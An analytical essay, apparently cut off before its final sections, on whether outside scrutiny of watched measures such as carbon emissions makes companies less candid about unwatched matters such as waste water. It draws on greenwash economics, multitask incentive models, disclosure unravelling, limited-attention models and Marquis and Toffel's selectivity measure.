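# Selective reporting on matters outsiders do not watch: evidence from pollution, care homes and AI developers

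## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Suppose a manufacturer publishes its carbon dioxide emissions every year. An outside auditor checks the figure, investors compare it with competitors' figures, and the manufacturer reports it accurately even when it goes up. The same manufacturer also pipes waste water into a river. No investor asks about the water, no newspaper has written about it, and the manufacturer leaves it out of its annual environmental report. Everything in the report is true, but a reader will think better of the company than the full facts justify.

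Selective disclosure means publishing favourable facts and leaving out unfavourable ones, so that true statements give a false overall picture. Lyon and Maxwell's *Greenwash* (2011), an economic model of selective environmental disclosure, describes it as "telling the truth, but not the whole truth" and distinguishes it from disinformation, which involves saying false things. In a 2007 survey of 1,018 products in large US and Canadian stores, cited in *Greenwash*, the marketing firm Terrachoice found that 57% made a claim with a hidden trade-off, such as calling paper green because of its recycled content without mentioning the energy and water used to make it.

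Scrutiny is attention from regulators, journalists, campaigners, investors or researchers that makes a misleading report risky for a company, mostly because getting caught damages its reputation. A watched measure is a fact that outsiders follow, compare across firms and can often check, like the manufacturer's carbon figure. An unwatched matter bears on the same judgement, such as whether the company is clean, but few outsiders follow it or can check it. The waste water is unwatched now, but it would become watched if a local newspaper sent someone to test the river.

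The weak version of the claim is that firms report watched measures honestly and stay selective about the rest. The strong version adds that watching some measures makes firms less open, or worse behaved, on the others. Economists have offered two reasons to expect this, one being that tasks compete for effort and the other that attention is limited. The difference matters to anyone who writes a disclosure rule because, under the strong version, forcing firms to publish a single figure would lead them to disclose less or behave worse on other matters. The question comes up for factories, power plants and nursing homes, and more recently for companies that develop AI models, which publish scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which outsiders compare models) alongside safety information that is harder to check.

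The manufacturer may publish its carbon figure even if it is dreadful, because people would notice its absence. Whether a company counts as selective can therefore depend on the definition. *Environmental disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) defines a company as selective when it discloses many relatively inconsequential indicators and withholds the consequential ones. A company that publishes a very large carbon figure and hides a smaller water problem would look fairly candid under that definition. Under Lyon and Maxwell's, it is still selective as long as it also publishes some good news.

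A company can also avoid being selective by saying nothing, and US securities law treats that case separately. Macquarie Infrastructure, whose subsidiary stored a high-sulphur fuel oil, had not discussed a coming international cap on sulphur in ship fuel in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced a drop in the storage its customers had contracted for, the share price fell 41%, and an investor sued. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the rule the investor relied on covers half-truths, meaning true statements that leave out critical qualifying information, but not pure omissions, where a company stays silent. By that distinction, a manufacturer that calls itself clean on the basis of its carbon figure is telling a half-truth, while publishing only a table of carbon emissions, with no wider claim, is closer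 to a pure omission.

The distinction is little comfort to the people living along the river, and anyone measuring candour has to track both how misleading reports are and how much they disclose. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, more pressure from activists deters greenwash but also leads some firms to disclose less about their environmental performance, so reports could become less misleading while the public learns less.

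### Four findings that look alike

Researchers who look for the manufacturer's pattern across many firms could find any of four things. A reporting gap is a difference in candour between watched and unwatched matters, whatever its cause. A widening gap is a reporting gap that grows over time. Displacement is a fall in candour or performance on unwatched matters caused by scrutiny of watched ones. Spillover is an improvement on unwatched matters caused by the same scrutiny, perhaps because a company that has hired people to measure its carbon emissions can have them measure its water use at little extra cost.

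A gap, however wide, cannot establish displacement or spillover, because both are claims about cause and a gap is only a description. Four invented companies show why. Candour here means the share of the important facts on a subject that a company publishes. Suppose that a new rule brings scrutiny to carbon but not to water, and that a year later all four companies publish 90% of the carbon facts and 40% of the water facts. A researcher who looks only at that year sees the same 50-point gap at each company.

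| Company | Carbon candour, before and after | Water candour, before and after | Gap, before and after | What happened on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90%, 90% | 40%, 40% | 50, 50 | Nothing; the gap is older than the rule |
| Birch | 60%, 90% | 40%, 40% | 20, 50 | Nothing; the gap widened because carbon reporting improved |
| Cedar | 60%, 90% | 60%, 40% | 0, 50 | Worse, as displacement predicts |
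| Elm | 60%, 90% | 20%, 40% | 40, 50 | Better, as spillover predicts |

Elm is a difficult case because its gap widened in the same year that it doubled what it publishes about water. A study that tracked only the gap would group Elm with Cedar, but the water column shows the difference between them.

Even Cedar's case is weaker evidence than it seems. The company may have cut its reporting staff in a bad year and dropped the water pages for that reason, as it would have done without the rule. Birch's unchanged reporting on water doesn't show that the rule had no effect, either. If companies everywhere were publishing more about water in those years, Birch would have done so too without the rule. Its lack of increase could then be displacement, because a fall, in the definition of displacement, means a fall compared with what would have happened without the scrutiny.

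With real companies, it is easy to mistake a gap in conduct for evidence that strict rules in one place made conduct worse elsewhere. Lyon and Maxwell repeat a charge from a 2003 list of the worst greenwashers that the cruise line Royal Caribbean cited its advanced waste water treatment as a sign of environmental progress, yet had installed it on only 3 of its 26 ships. Those 3 ships sailed in Alaska, where state law set the strictest standards in the industry. The example shows a gap in conduct between strictly regulated waters and other waters, along with selective publicity, but a count of ships in one year cannot settle whether the Alaskan law made the other 23 ships dirtier. They may have gone on exactly as before, and the company may even have learned from complying with the law how to run equipment that it could later install elsewhere.

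### Moved harm, moved silence and plain ignorance

Displacement can affect what a firm does or what it reports. In displaced conduct, the harm moves to where nobody measures it. For example, the manufacturer might meet a carbon target by switching to a process that burns less fuel but pollutes more water. In displaced reporting, the plant discharges what it always did, but the company drops the water page from its report.

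Displaced conduct and displaced reporting can each occur without the other, so they need different evidence. A company could shift its pollution into the river and say so openly, or clean up its discharge while publishing less about it. River samples taken over several years can reveal displaced conduct without company reports. Detecting displaced reporting takes both the samples and the reports, since a company might publish less about water only because it has less to report. Research on reporting rules makes a similar distinction. *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting*, by Christensen, Hail and Leuz, reviews what compulsory reporting on corporate social responsibility (CSR) might do to US firms, and treats effects on firm behaviour separately from effects on capital markets and on stakeholders other than investors.

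A firm may also stay silent because it does not have the information. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, each of a firm's activities turns out well or badly for the environment, and there is only some probability that the manager learns the result in time to disclose it. Earlier theory by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts had shown that if disclosure costs nothing and outsiders know that the firm has the information, they can make it disclose by assuming the worst about anything missing. If outsiders are unsure whether the manager knows, assuming the worst would also punish firms that honestly do not know, so a firm with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. In the model, a good environmental management system makes a firm better informed about its own impacts, which reduces the incentive to greenwash.

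Some reporting standards try to make firms explain why they have left information out. Under GRI (2021), the Global Reporting Initiative's standard for sustainability reports, a company that claims full accordance and omits a required item must generally name the item and give one of four reasons: the item does not apply to the company, the law forbids collecting or publishing it, the company considers it confidential, or the information is unavailable or incomplete. A company that gives the last reason must also explain why, and describe what it is doing to obtain the information and by when. A manufacturer that has never measured its waste water would report the information as unavailable, while one that has measured it but does not want to disclose the results could cite confidentiality. GRI warns that frequent use of either reason makes a report less credible.

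The list of reasons has limits as a research tool because companies fill it in themselves and also decide which topics are material, meaning important enough to cover. Where GRI has no standard for their industry, they need not list the topics they judged not material, so a company that decides this about water may leave no trace of the decision.

A company can also choose not to collect data. Scrutiny of its carbon emissions could lead it to spend its whole monitoring budget on carbon and stop sampling the river, and it could then truthfully say that it has no water data. This would count as displaced reporting, because outsiders would have lost the information as a result of the scrutiny, but it would not be concealment, because the company would not be withholding any data. Telling this case apart from concealment requires evidence of what the company knew.

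### What a good test needs

Firm evidence on this is scarce. In *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, a survey of research on disclosure rules, Leuz and Wysocki (2015) found that evidence on the rules' causal effects was "still relatively rare" and that evidence on their real effects, meaning changes in what firms do, was lacking. A convincing test of displacement needs scrutiny that changed for outside reasons, data on the same firms before and after the change, a source of information on the unwatched matter that does not depend on the firm, and a comparison group.

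Good evidence requires scrutiny to change for reasons unrelated to firms' conduct, because scrutiny normally follows conduct. Marquis and Toffel argue in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* that environmentally damaging firms attract more attention, and that activists tend to pick targets that are visible or already struggling with the issue. Any difference in candour between heavily watched and little-watched firms may therefore come from the pollution that drew the attention. Firms can also influence what outsiders watch. A company that does well on carbon has good reason to publicise it, which helps make carbon the figure that everyone follows. A law that applies above some size threshold, or a new satellite that can detect a previously undetectable pollutant, provides a much better test, since no single firm chose it. But legislators sometimes pass laws in response to a scandal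 at the very firms in question, and firms may start to adjust when the bill appears, well before it takes effect.

Researchers must follow the same firms over time because the set of firms that report keeps changing. Marquis and Toffel note that the number of companies issuing environmental or sustainability reports has grown dramatically since the first ones appeared in 1989. Newcomers may well be less forthcoming than the first companies, which volunteered to report. Average candour could then fall from one year to the next even if no company became less candid.

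A case that Lyon and Maxwell take from research by Kim and Lyon shows most clearly why researchers need an independent source. Under a voluntary programme of the US Department of Energy, electric utilities could report their greenhouse gas emissions either for the whole company or for single projects. From 1995 to 2003, participating utilities reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, and utilities outside the programme cut theirs. The programme's rules allowed participants to report successful projects and omit their total emissions. A researcher with only the programme's reports would have concluded that the participants were reducing their emissions. Any study that uses a firm's own reports to find out what the firm left out of them has the same problem. Inspections and air monitors are better sources, though inspectors visit some places more than others, and leaked information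 depends on somebody deciding to disclose it.

A comparison group accounts for other changes at the time, such as a recession or rising expectations of openness, that affect firms whether or not a new rule covers them. The standard method here is difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call "arguably the most popular quasi-experimental research design". Quasi-experimental means that events, rather than the researcher, decide who gets the treatment. The method compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose companies under a new carbon rule go from publishing 60% of the important water facts to publishing 40%, while similar companies outside the rule go from 55% to 45%. The rule's estimated effect on water reporting is a fall of 10 points, the difference between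 the 20-point and 10-point falls.

The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the rule the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they usually check whether the groups moved together in the years before the rule. That check supports the assumption but does not prove it. The comparison group may also react to the rule. If companies in that group expect the rule to reach them and cut the pages they devote to water, the estimate will understate the displacement.

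The test has to compare the change in water reporting at firms that came under scrutiny with the change at firms that did not. A researcher with no unaffected firms might instead compare the change in carbon reporting with the change in water reporting inside the same companies and call that a difference-in-differences. The arithmetic is the same, but the result is only the change in the gap between carbon and water reporting, which would widen at Birch, Cedar and Elm alike.

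These four conditions are the standard for each of the cases that follow, but a case that misses one can still support a smaller conclusion. Without a change in outside scrutiny, a study can document a gap but provides little evidence of its cause. If the firms differ from year to year, an apparent change in candour may reflect a change in which firms were studied. If the firm is the only source on the unwatched matter, a researcher can count what it published but can only guess at what it left out. If there is no comparison group, a fall in candour after a rule is introduced is a reason to look for one.

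## Two arguments for displacement: competing tasks and limited attention

Scrutiny of a manufacturer's carbon emissions might make it less open about its waste water for two reasons. Openness about each may draw on the same staff, money and tolerance for legal risk, so more openness about carbon leaves less for water. Or readers who concentrate on carbon may not notice that the water figures are missing, so leaving them out does the company less harm. Economists have built formal models of both arguments, and in both a small change to the assumptions is enough to turn displacement into a plain gap or into spillover.

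### Rewarding one task among several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who pays a worker to do several tasks and can measure some of them better than others. Its opening example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that standardised tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills. If the opponents are right, a fixed salary could be better than a bonus, even if the tests measure basic skills very well.

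Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can see whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done without attention to detail is worthless. The builder will work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he divides them as the homeowner asks. If the contract adds a bonus for speed, every hour he spends on detail reduces his bonus, so he spends all his hours on speed and the job is worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

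This proof assumes that the builder's hours are perfectly interchangeable, which guarantees that paying more for one task draws effort away from the others. The paper also has a more general version, in which the outcome depends on whether effort on one task makes effort on another harder or easier. If teaching basic skills makes it harder to teach creative thinking as well, the tasks compete and the employer should pay a smaller bonus for test scores. If it makes teaching creative thinking easier, the employer should pay a larger one.

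In disclosure, the company takes the worker's place and outsiders take the employer's. Candour takes effort, because the company has to collect the figures, check them, get them past the lawyers and deal with the complaints. The reward for that effort is whatever the company gains by being candid or avoids losing by not getting caught, and scrutiny raises it. The employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model chooses all the rewards and can keep one low to protect another task, but nobody chooses how much scrutiny a company gets in total. Their results about the best contract therefore don't apply directly to disclosure, but the argument for displacement needs only their account of how a worker responds to given rewards, which does apply.

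Suppose the manufacturer puts effort t1 into candour about carbon and t2 into candour about water, and its rewards for each unit of effort are a1 and a2. The effort costs the company ½(t1² + t2²) + d·t1·t2, where d lies between −1 and 1. The squared terms make each extra bit of effort cost more than the last. When d is positive, work on carbon raises the cost of work on water, and when d is negative, it lowers that cost.

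The company adds effort on carbon until the next bit costs as much as it brings in, which happens when a1 = t1 + d·t2. On water the same reasoning gives a2 = t2 + d·t1. Solving the two equations together gives

t1 = (a1 − d·a2)/(1 − d²) and t2 = (a2 − d·a1)/(1 − d²).

Suppose journalists become interested in carbon, which raises a1, the reward for candour about carbon, from 0.4 to 0.7, while the reward for candour about water stays at 0.4.

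| Link between the tasks | Carbon effort, before and after | Water effort, before and after | Gap, before and after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5 (compete) | 0.27, 0.67 | 0.27, 0.07 | 0, 0.60 | Displacement |
| d = 0 (independent) | 0.40, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0, 0.30 | Only a gap |
| d = −0.5 (reinforce) | 0.80, 1.20 | 0.80, 1.00 | 0, 0.20 | Spillover |

The starting levels differ because d also affects the cost of the original mix, so the relevant comparison is between the changes. As with Birch, Cedar and Elm, the gap appears in every row, and the rows can be distinguished only by the water column.

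In the top row, the company's extra work on carbon has raised the cost of candour about water. At the old level of effort on water, further candour would cost 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.67, or 0.60, per unit and bring in only 0.40. The company cuts back until the cost falls to 0.40, which leaves it doing almost nothing on water. If a1 rose to 0.8, it would do nothing on water.

The top row also shows when extra scrutiny does more harm than good. The company becomes 0.4 units more candid about carbon and 0.2 units less candid about water. The loss is always d times the gain, as long as the company is still somewhat candid about both. When d is 0.5, people who care more than twice as much about candour on water as on carbon would be better off without the extra scrutiny.

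Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy follows from the same arithmetic. An employer can get more effort on a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks, but an employer who cannot measure the task can only do the second. Applied to disclosure, this would mean easing the pressure over carbon to protect reporting on water. That is an odd thing to ask of a regulator, and it would be a mistake if d is zero or negative, because the public would get less candid reporting on carbon without any improvement on water.

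Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence is mainly about how employers design jobs. Research on the electronics industry had found that firms tended to use their own sales employees, rather than independent representatives, where it was hard to measure what each salesperson sold. That fits the model, since a firm that cannot measure performance well has more reason to avoid strong commissions. But it does little to establish the sign of d when a company reports on two kinds of pollution.

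### When candour on two matters competes

The most obvious reason for d to be positive is staff time. If the same few people compile all of a manufacturer's environmental data, and investors start sending them long questionnaires about carbon, they will have fewer hours for water until the company hires someone. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer should avoid this problem by giving easily monitored tasks to one worker and hard-to-monitor tasks to another, so that strong rewards for the first can't pull effort away from the second's tasks. The manufacturer could set up a separate water team, but that wouldn't help with anything the two teams still share, such as the budget or the lawyer who approves both sets of figures.

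Legal risk could push d either way. The subjects compete if the company's lawyers will accept only a certain number of damaging admissions in a year, because a full account of a bad carbon record uses up some of that allowance. A plaintiff could also cite the carbon and water admissions together as evidence of careless management. But the Macquarie ruling makes a half-truth riskier than silence, so a manufacturer that has called itself clean may find it safer to publish the water figures too. This protection is fairly weak, since the company can stop calling itself clean instead.

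Shared data systems make d negative. To report carbon accurately, a company needs meters, a database, a procedure for each plant to send in its readings, and an auditor who understands all of it. Once these exist, adding water costs much less than starting from nothing. Habit may also lower d. A management team that has published a bad carbon figure and seen the share price hold up may be less nervous about publishing a bad water figure.

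Conduct has its own d, which can differ from the one for reporting. A filter that takes sulphur out of chimney gas and washes it into the waste water makes the air cleaner but the water dirtier, whereas burning less coal reduces both carbon dioxide and sulphur. A company could therefore find it cheaper to report on two pollutants together but more expensive to reduce them together. Scrutiny of one pollutant would then improve the company's reporting on the other but lead it to do less to reduce it.

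The sign of the effect may also change over time. In the first year of a new carbon rule, the reporting staff are overworked and the database doesn't exist yet, so water reporting may suffer. A few years later, they have the database and some spare time, so water reporting may improve. A one-year study could therefore correctly find displacement while a longer study of the same firms correctly finds spillover.

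### Why silence should count as bad news

The table held a2, the reward for candour about water, at 0.4 throughout, but limited attention is a reason to think a2 would fall. If it dropped from 0.4 to 0.1 because readers had stopped following the subject, the company's effort on water would drop to 0.1 even with d at zero. This argument depends on the subjects competing for readers, whether or not they also compete for staff.

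The limited-attention argument is easiest to understand as a breakdown of the older result that outsiders can force disclosure by assuming the worst about anything missing. Economists usually call this unravelling, and Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked it out for sellers who know more than buyers. Suppose that companies' water records run evenly from 0, the worst, to 100, the best, and that each company knows its own record, can publish it for free and cannot lie about it. If all of them stayed silent, readers would assume that each was average, at 50, so every company above 50 would gain by publishing. The silent companies would then average 25, and once readers worked this out, every company above 25 would publish too. The average of the rest would drop to 12.5,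 and so on, until only a company with a record of 0 had nothing to gain by publishing.

If unravelling worked in practice, selective disclosure would be a small problem and nobody would need a rule requiring companies to publish. But Milgrom's model leaves out doubt about what a company knows, and in Lyon and Maxwell's model that doubt lets firms with bad news stay silent. Milgrom's buyer can tell whenever a salesman holds back a fact about a product, as if the buyer could check the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. Readers of the manufacturer's report can hardly do that if they don't know that the manufacturer has a pipe into the river.

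Milgrom then considers a salesman who has many facts and a buyer who can take in only a few. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts and leaves out the rest. The buyer allows for this by assuming that each unreported fact is no better than the worst one he was told, but he still cannot tell a product whose hidden facts are mediocre from one whose hidden facts are terrible.

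Unravelling is often incomplete in markets. *Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention* (Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh, 2004) cites research on salad dressing. Before US law made nutrition labels compulsory, some brands printed their fat content voluntarily, and most of these were low in fat. After the law took effect, the fattier dressings lost market share. If shoppers had already taken a missing label as a sign of high fat, they would have learned nothing from the new labels and sales should not have changed. The paper also says that drug companies often publicise promising drugs and stop mentioning the ones that fail. Pfizer's 2001 annual report praised an experimental antidepressant. Analysts gradually inferred that the company may have dropped it, but confirmation came only in 2004, after journalists asked.

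### When only some readers notice silence

Unravelling can fail because some readers don't notice missing information. Let q be the share of readers who notice a company's silence about its water record and interpret it correctly. The others assume that any company that hasn't published its record has an average one, 50. For simplicity, assume everyone reads whatever the company does publish.

There will be a cutoff, T, below which companies stay silent. A company exactly at the cutoff gets a rating of T if it publishes. If it stays silent, the inattentive readers rate it at 50 and the attentive ones at T/2, the average of the silent companies, so its overall rating is 50(1 − q) + q·T/2. At the cutoff the company doesn't care which it does, so the two ratings are equal, and solving for T gives

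T = 50(1 − q)/(1 − q/2).

The cutoff T is 0 when everyone notices silence (q = 1), so unravelling is complete, and 50 when nobody does (q = 0), so every company with a below-average record stays silent. Records are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so T is also the percentage of companies that stay silent.

Attention substitution means that attention given to one measure leaves less for others, so an organisation loses less by staying silent about them. Suppose 55% of readers notice silence about carbon and 55% notice silence about water, and then a campaign about climate change shifts their attention from water to carbon. The table shows the result beside two cases in which the campaign brings in new attention and takes none from water. The attention figures are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

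| What happens to attention | Share noticing silence on carbon, on water | Companies silent on carbon, on water |
|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 0.55, 0.55 | 31%, 31% |
| Moves from water to carbon | 0.90, 0.20 | 9%, 44% |
| Grows on carbon, stays the same on water | 0.90, 0.55 | 9%, 31% |
| Grows on both | 0.90, 0.70 | 9%, 23% |

In the second row, 100 companies each decide whether to publish on two subjects, and the number of those 200 decisions that end in silence falls from 62 to just under 54. A researcher who counted published indicators would record an improvement, but the remaining silence is concentrated on water.

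The readers are no better off, however. A company at the cutoff is indifferent between reporting and staying silent, so the average rating of a silent company equals the cutoff, while the true average of the silent companies is half of it. Before the campaign, readers overrate each silent company by about 15.5 points on each subject. Afterwards they overrate companies silent about carbon by 4.5 points and those silent about water by 22. Averaged over all 100 companies and added across the two subjects, the excess credit rises slightly, from 9.6 points to 10.3, because although there is less silence in total, more of it is about water, where readers overrate silent companies most.

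Total silence falls partly because records are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and with other distributions it could rise. Silence about water rises even without that assumption, but only if attention to water falls. The bottom two rows show what happens if it doesn't.

### What the published models add

The formula for T is a special case of one in the paper by Hirshleifer and colleagues, whose model also allows for readers who miss what a company has published. If a share p of readers take in published figures, a share q notice when none are published, and records are evenly spread, the cutoff is 100(p − q)/(2p − q). This reduces to the formula for T when p is 1.

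Adding p creates a problem for the attention argument, because the two kinds of attention have opposite effects. Companies disclose more when more readers notice silence, but less when more readers take in the published figures, since a company with a poor record has less to fear from publishing it if few people will read it. Suppose 20% of readers notice silence about water. If everyone reads published water figures, companies below 44 stay silent. If only half do, the cutoff falls to 37.5, and if only 20% do, every company publishes. If readers ignore a subject completely, a company has no reason to hide its figures on it.

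So the argument predicts silence only where readers would react to a bad figure but wouldn't miss an absent one. That describes many subjects reasonably well. People who have never wondered about a factory's waste water would still be angry to read that it was killing fish. Where readers barely look at all, we should instead expect companies to publish bad figures in places or at times that get little attention. Hirshleifer and colleagues cite research on earnings announcements that fits this. Firms are much more likely to release bad news on Fridays, and share prices react less to Friday announcements at first but catch up over the following weeks.

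They also model two arenas of disclosure that compete for the same readers, each of whom can attend to only one. A disclosure attracts attention in proportion to its salience, meaning how much it stands out, which they measure from 0 to 1. When regulation forces more disclosure in one arena, disclosure in the other falls. This is the closest published result to displacement through attention, but each arena has its own discloser. The model describes, say, an energy company that can get away with disclosing less because investors are busy with technology shares. It doesn't cover a single firm choosing what to publish on two subjects, though they mention such a case in passing, in which a firm's announcement of an acquisition distracts investors from a missed earnings forecast.

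The effect in their model is modest. With the salience of both arenas at 0.5, their equations give a cutoff of 30 in each. If a regulator then forces full disclosure in one, the cutoff in the other rises to 33. At the highest salience the model allows, it rises from 41 to 50. The rise from 31 to 44 that I gave earlier depended on a large shift in attention, which I assumed.

*Disclosing Multiple Product Attributes* (Sun, 2011) explains selective disclosure without assuming inattention. In the model, buyers already know a product's overall quality, which everyone would like to be higher. The seller decides whether to reveal a second attribute that is a matter of taste, such as the balance between text and pictures in a magazine. Sellers with higher known quality are less likely to reveal this second attribute, because they can sell to nearly everybody at a high price and revealing it would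 only put some buyers off, whereas a seller with a weak product needs to attract the buyers whose tastes it suits.

Her supporting evidence is thin, and she calls it preliminary. In November 2006, 49 of the 100 best-selling magazines on Amazon offered free trials, but only 4 of the 13 among them that had recently won a national award for general excellence did. With 13 award winners, one or two different decisions would change the comparison considerably.

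If the result carries over to companies and pollution, scrutiny could cause displacement in another way. Scrutiny of carbon might establish that a manufacturer is a clean company, which would leave it with less need to volunteer anything about its water. But the analogy is loose, because dirty water isn't a matter of taste, and Sun finds that higher quality makes disclosure more likely when buyers know neither attribute and the seller must reveal both or neither. An environmental report is most like the case in which a seller can reveal either attribute separately. Sun leaves that case to future research, but conjectures that high-quality sellers whose second attribute is unpopular would reveal only their quality.

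A more basic objection to attention models is that they assume the inattention they are supposed to explain. Duke University's *Costly information processing* (2025), a set of lecture slides, raises this objection to an earlier paper by Hirshleifer and Teoh. It suggests a theory of rational inattention, in which people decide what to ignore by weighing the effort of processing information against its value. The objection also applies to the invented shares in the table above. If people choose what to read, a campaign about carbon might attract readers who had ignored the environment, without drawing anyone away from water. Hirshleifer and colleagues partly answer the objection with a version of their model in which readers choose in advance how to divide their attention, and they report that the main conclusions still hold for a single arena.

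### Attention inside the company

Managers have limited attention too. Hirshleifer and colleagues note that economic research on limited attention dealt at first mostly with managers and other decision-makers in organisations, and only later with outside audiences. In 1997 the management scholar William Ocasio built a theory of the firm on this limit. He argued that what a company does depends on which issues its decision-makers focus on, which in turn depends on the meetings, reports and procedures that put issues in front of them.

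What reaches those meetings depends partly on outside scrutiny. If investors ask about carbon on every call, the chief executive will want the carbon figure beforehand, someone will add it to the monthly report, and the board will notice when it gets worse. But if nobody asks about the river, the water readings will stay in a spreadsheet at the plant, and no one senior will find out when the discharge increases.

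Readers' inattention makes it easier for a company to conceal a problem it knows about, whereas managers' inattention means that they don't know about the problem. Managers' inattention therefore predicts worse conduct as well as less reporting, since they can't fix a problem they haven't heard of. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need internal records showing who had seen the water data, which outsiders usually get only through lawsuits or leaks.

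Managers who focus on what outsiders watch may also learn something they can use elsewhere. For example, a board embarrassed by a carbon figure it had never seen may ask what else it hasn't been shown. Whether it asks probably depends on the people on the board, which neither kind of model accounts for.

### Reputation and the case for spillover

In both arguments, the manufacturer is rewarded separately for carbon and water reporting, but many companies would say that they have one reputation. If a newspaper catches the manufacturer hiding its waste water, readers may stop believing its carbon figures too. The more the manufacturer has invested in being known for honest carbon reporting, the more it stands to lose, so in that case a2 goes up when a1 does.

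In the multitask example, with d at 0.5, raising the carbon reward from 0.4 to 0.7 reduced effort on water from 0.27 to 0.07. Effort on water would have stayed at 0.27 if reputation had also raised the reward for candour about water from 0.4 to 0.55. In general, to keep effort on water constant, the water reward has to rise by d times the rise in the carbon reward, or half the rise in this example. For a company that thinks a water scandal would seriously damage its standing on carbon, the water reward could easily rise that much. If it rises further, the model gives spillover even though the tasks compete.

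Search works in a similar way. A journalist who has found one problem at a company has a reason to look for others, and she now has contacts there and an editor who wants another story. The company's water record can therefore become a watched measure because of something it did about carbon. Hirshleifer and colleagues allow for this when they discuss related arenas: news about one biotechnology company may draw investors to other biotechnology companies while pulling them away from different industries. Carbon and water at the same factory are closely related, and people who read about one are likely to be interested in the other. On that view, scrutiny of carbon would take attention from something more distant, such as how the company treats its suppliers' workers.

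The reputation argument is weak for matters that no outsider can check, because it depends on the risk of discovery. The manufacturer has to worry about the river because anyone with a sample bottle can test it, but it has less to worry about with a hazard inside the plant that only its own engineers can measure. A good reputation can also reduce suspicion. Outsiders who have checked the carbon figures for ten years and always found them right may take the rest on trust, as Sun's buyers do when they pay a high price for a well-regarded product without asking for details.

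Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether to expect displacement or spillover. Displacement seems most likely where the same few people handle both subjects and outsiders would struggle to find out what was omitted. Spillover seems more likely where the subjects share a data system and someone who follows one can easily check the other. Both situations will arise under a disclosure rule that requires publication of a single figure, often in the same industry.

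### Where the predictions differ

The two arguments make different predictions about which results companies will stop reporting. If the manufacturer drops its water page because its staff are busy with carbon, it will drop a good page about as readily as a bad one, and perhaps more readily if nobody is pressing for it. If companies drop the page because readers won't notice, only those with poor results will do so. In the attention example, when the cutoff rises from 31 to 44, the newly silent companies are those with records between 31 and 44, because the worst were silent already. A researcher with river samples could check whether the companies that stopped reporting after a carbon rule were middling performers, as attention substitution predicts, or a mixture of good and bad.

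Staffing can also help distinguish the two arguments. If competing tasks cause displacement, a company that hires a separate water team, or can afford as many reporting staff as it wants, should show little of it. If attention substitution is the cause, rich and poor companies should be affected alike, because the limited resource is readers' attention.

The best evidence would come from events that change one cause and leave the other alone. Suppose a new satellite measures every factory's carbon emissions and a website publishes the results. Readers turn to the carbon figures, but the companies have no extra reporting to do. Attention substitution predicts that the companies will then say less about water, while the competing-tasks argument, applied to reporting, predicts no change. Now suppose a regulator requires a long confidential filing on carbon. The reporting staff have much more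 work and readers have nothing new to look at, so only the competing-tasks argument predicts that the companies will say less about water.

Limited attention can also affect companies that the rule doesn't cover. If a new carbon rule for large manufacturers absorbs investors' attention, fewer people may notice when smaller manufacturers outside the rule stay silent about water. A difference-in-differences study that used these smaller manufacturers as its comparison group would then understate the displacement. Competing tasks don't cause this problem, because companies outside the rule have no extra work.

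The competing-tasks argument applies directly to firms' conduct. Money spent on reducing carbon cannot be spent on treating waste water, whether or not anybody reads the reports. Readers' inattention affects conduct only indirectly, by reducing what a firm loses when it leaves a problem unfixed and unmentioned. Studies of conduct, such as those of US power plants after greenhouse gas reporting became compulsory and of nursing homes scored on only some kinds of care, are therefore better evidence about competing tasks than about readers' attention.

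## Company environmental reports: what a measure of selectivity can detect

If scrutiny of carbon makes companies disclose less about water, the effect should appear in their environmental reports, since companies decide most of what goes into them. The largest study of selectivity in these reports seems to be evidence against this. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou studied 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. The companies that did the most environmental damage were the least selective, particularly in countries where campaigners could most easily put pressure on them. Whether this counts against displacement depends on how the study measured selectivity.

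### Counting disclosures and weighing them

Marquis and Toffel calculate two ratios for each company and year. The absolute disclosure ratio is the share of the company's relevant environmental impacts for which it publishes a figure. The weighted disclosure ratio is the same share, with each impact weighted by the damage it does. Their score, selective disclosure magnitude, is the absolute ratio minus the weighted ratio. It is positive when a company publishes figures for many minor impacts but not for the major ones, and it can range from almost −1 to almost +1.

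The main example is a railroad company with 27 relevant pollutants that publishes figures for 22 of them, an absolute ratio of 0.81. The five it leaves out account for 49% of its environmental damage, so its weighted ratio is 0.51 and its score is 0.30.

The data come from Trucost, a company that sells environmental analysis to investors and businesses. Trucost splits each company's revenue among 464 industries. It then uses national pollution registers and models of trade between industries to estimate how much pollution results from a dollar of revenue in each industry, and multiplies the quantities by their estimated cost to society, such as $31 for each ton of greenhouse gas. Its researchers then check the company's reports and website for the impacts it has published. They count only numbers that cover the company's operations worldwide, so a company that says it releases arsenic into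 rivers but doesn't give the amount gets no credit.

This partly provides the independent source that a test of displacement needs, because a company cannot shorten the list of relevant impacts by staying silent about some of them. But the damage figures are mostly industry averages. If the manufacturer's pipe discharges ten times as much as a typical factory's, Trucost's model will still give it a typical factory's water damage. The study names only the registers of the US, Germany, the UK, Japan, Australia and Canada, while its sample includes companies from Indonesia, Pakistan and Peru, where factories may pollute quite differently. The score also treats published figures as accurate.

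### Why the most damaging companies score as less selective

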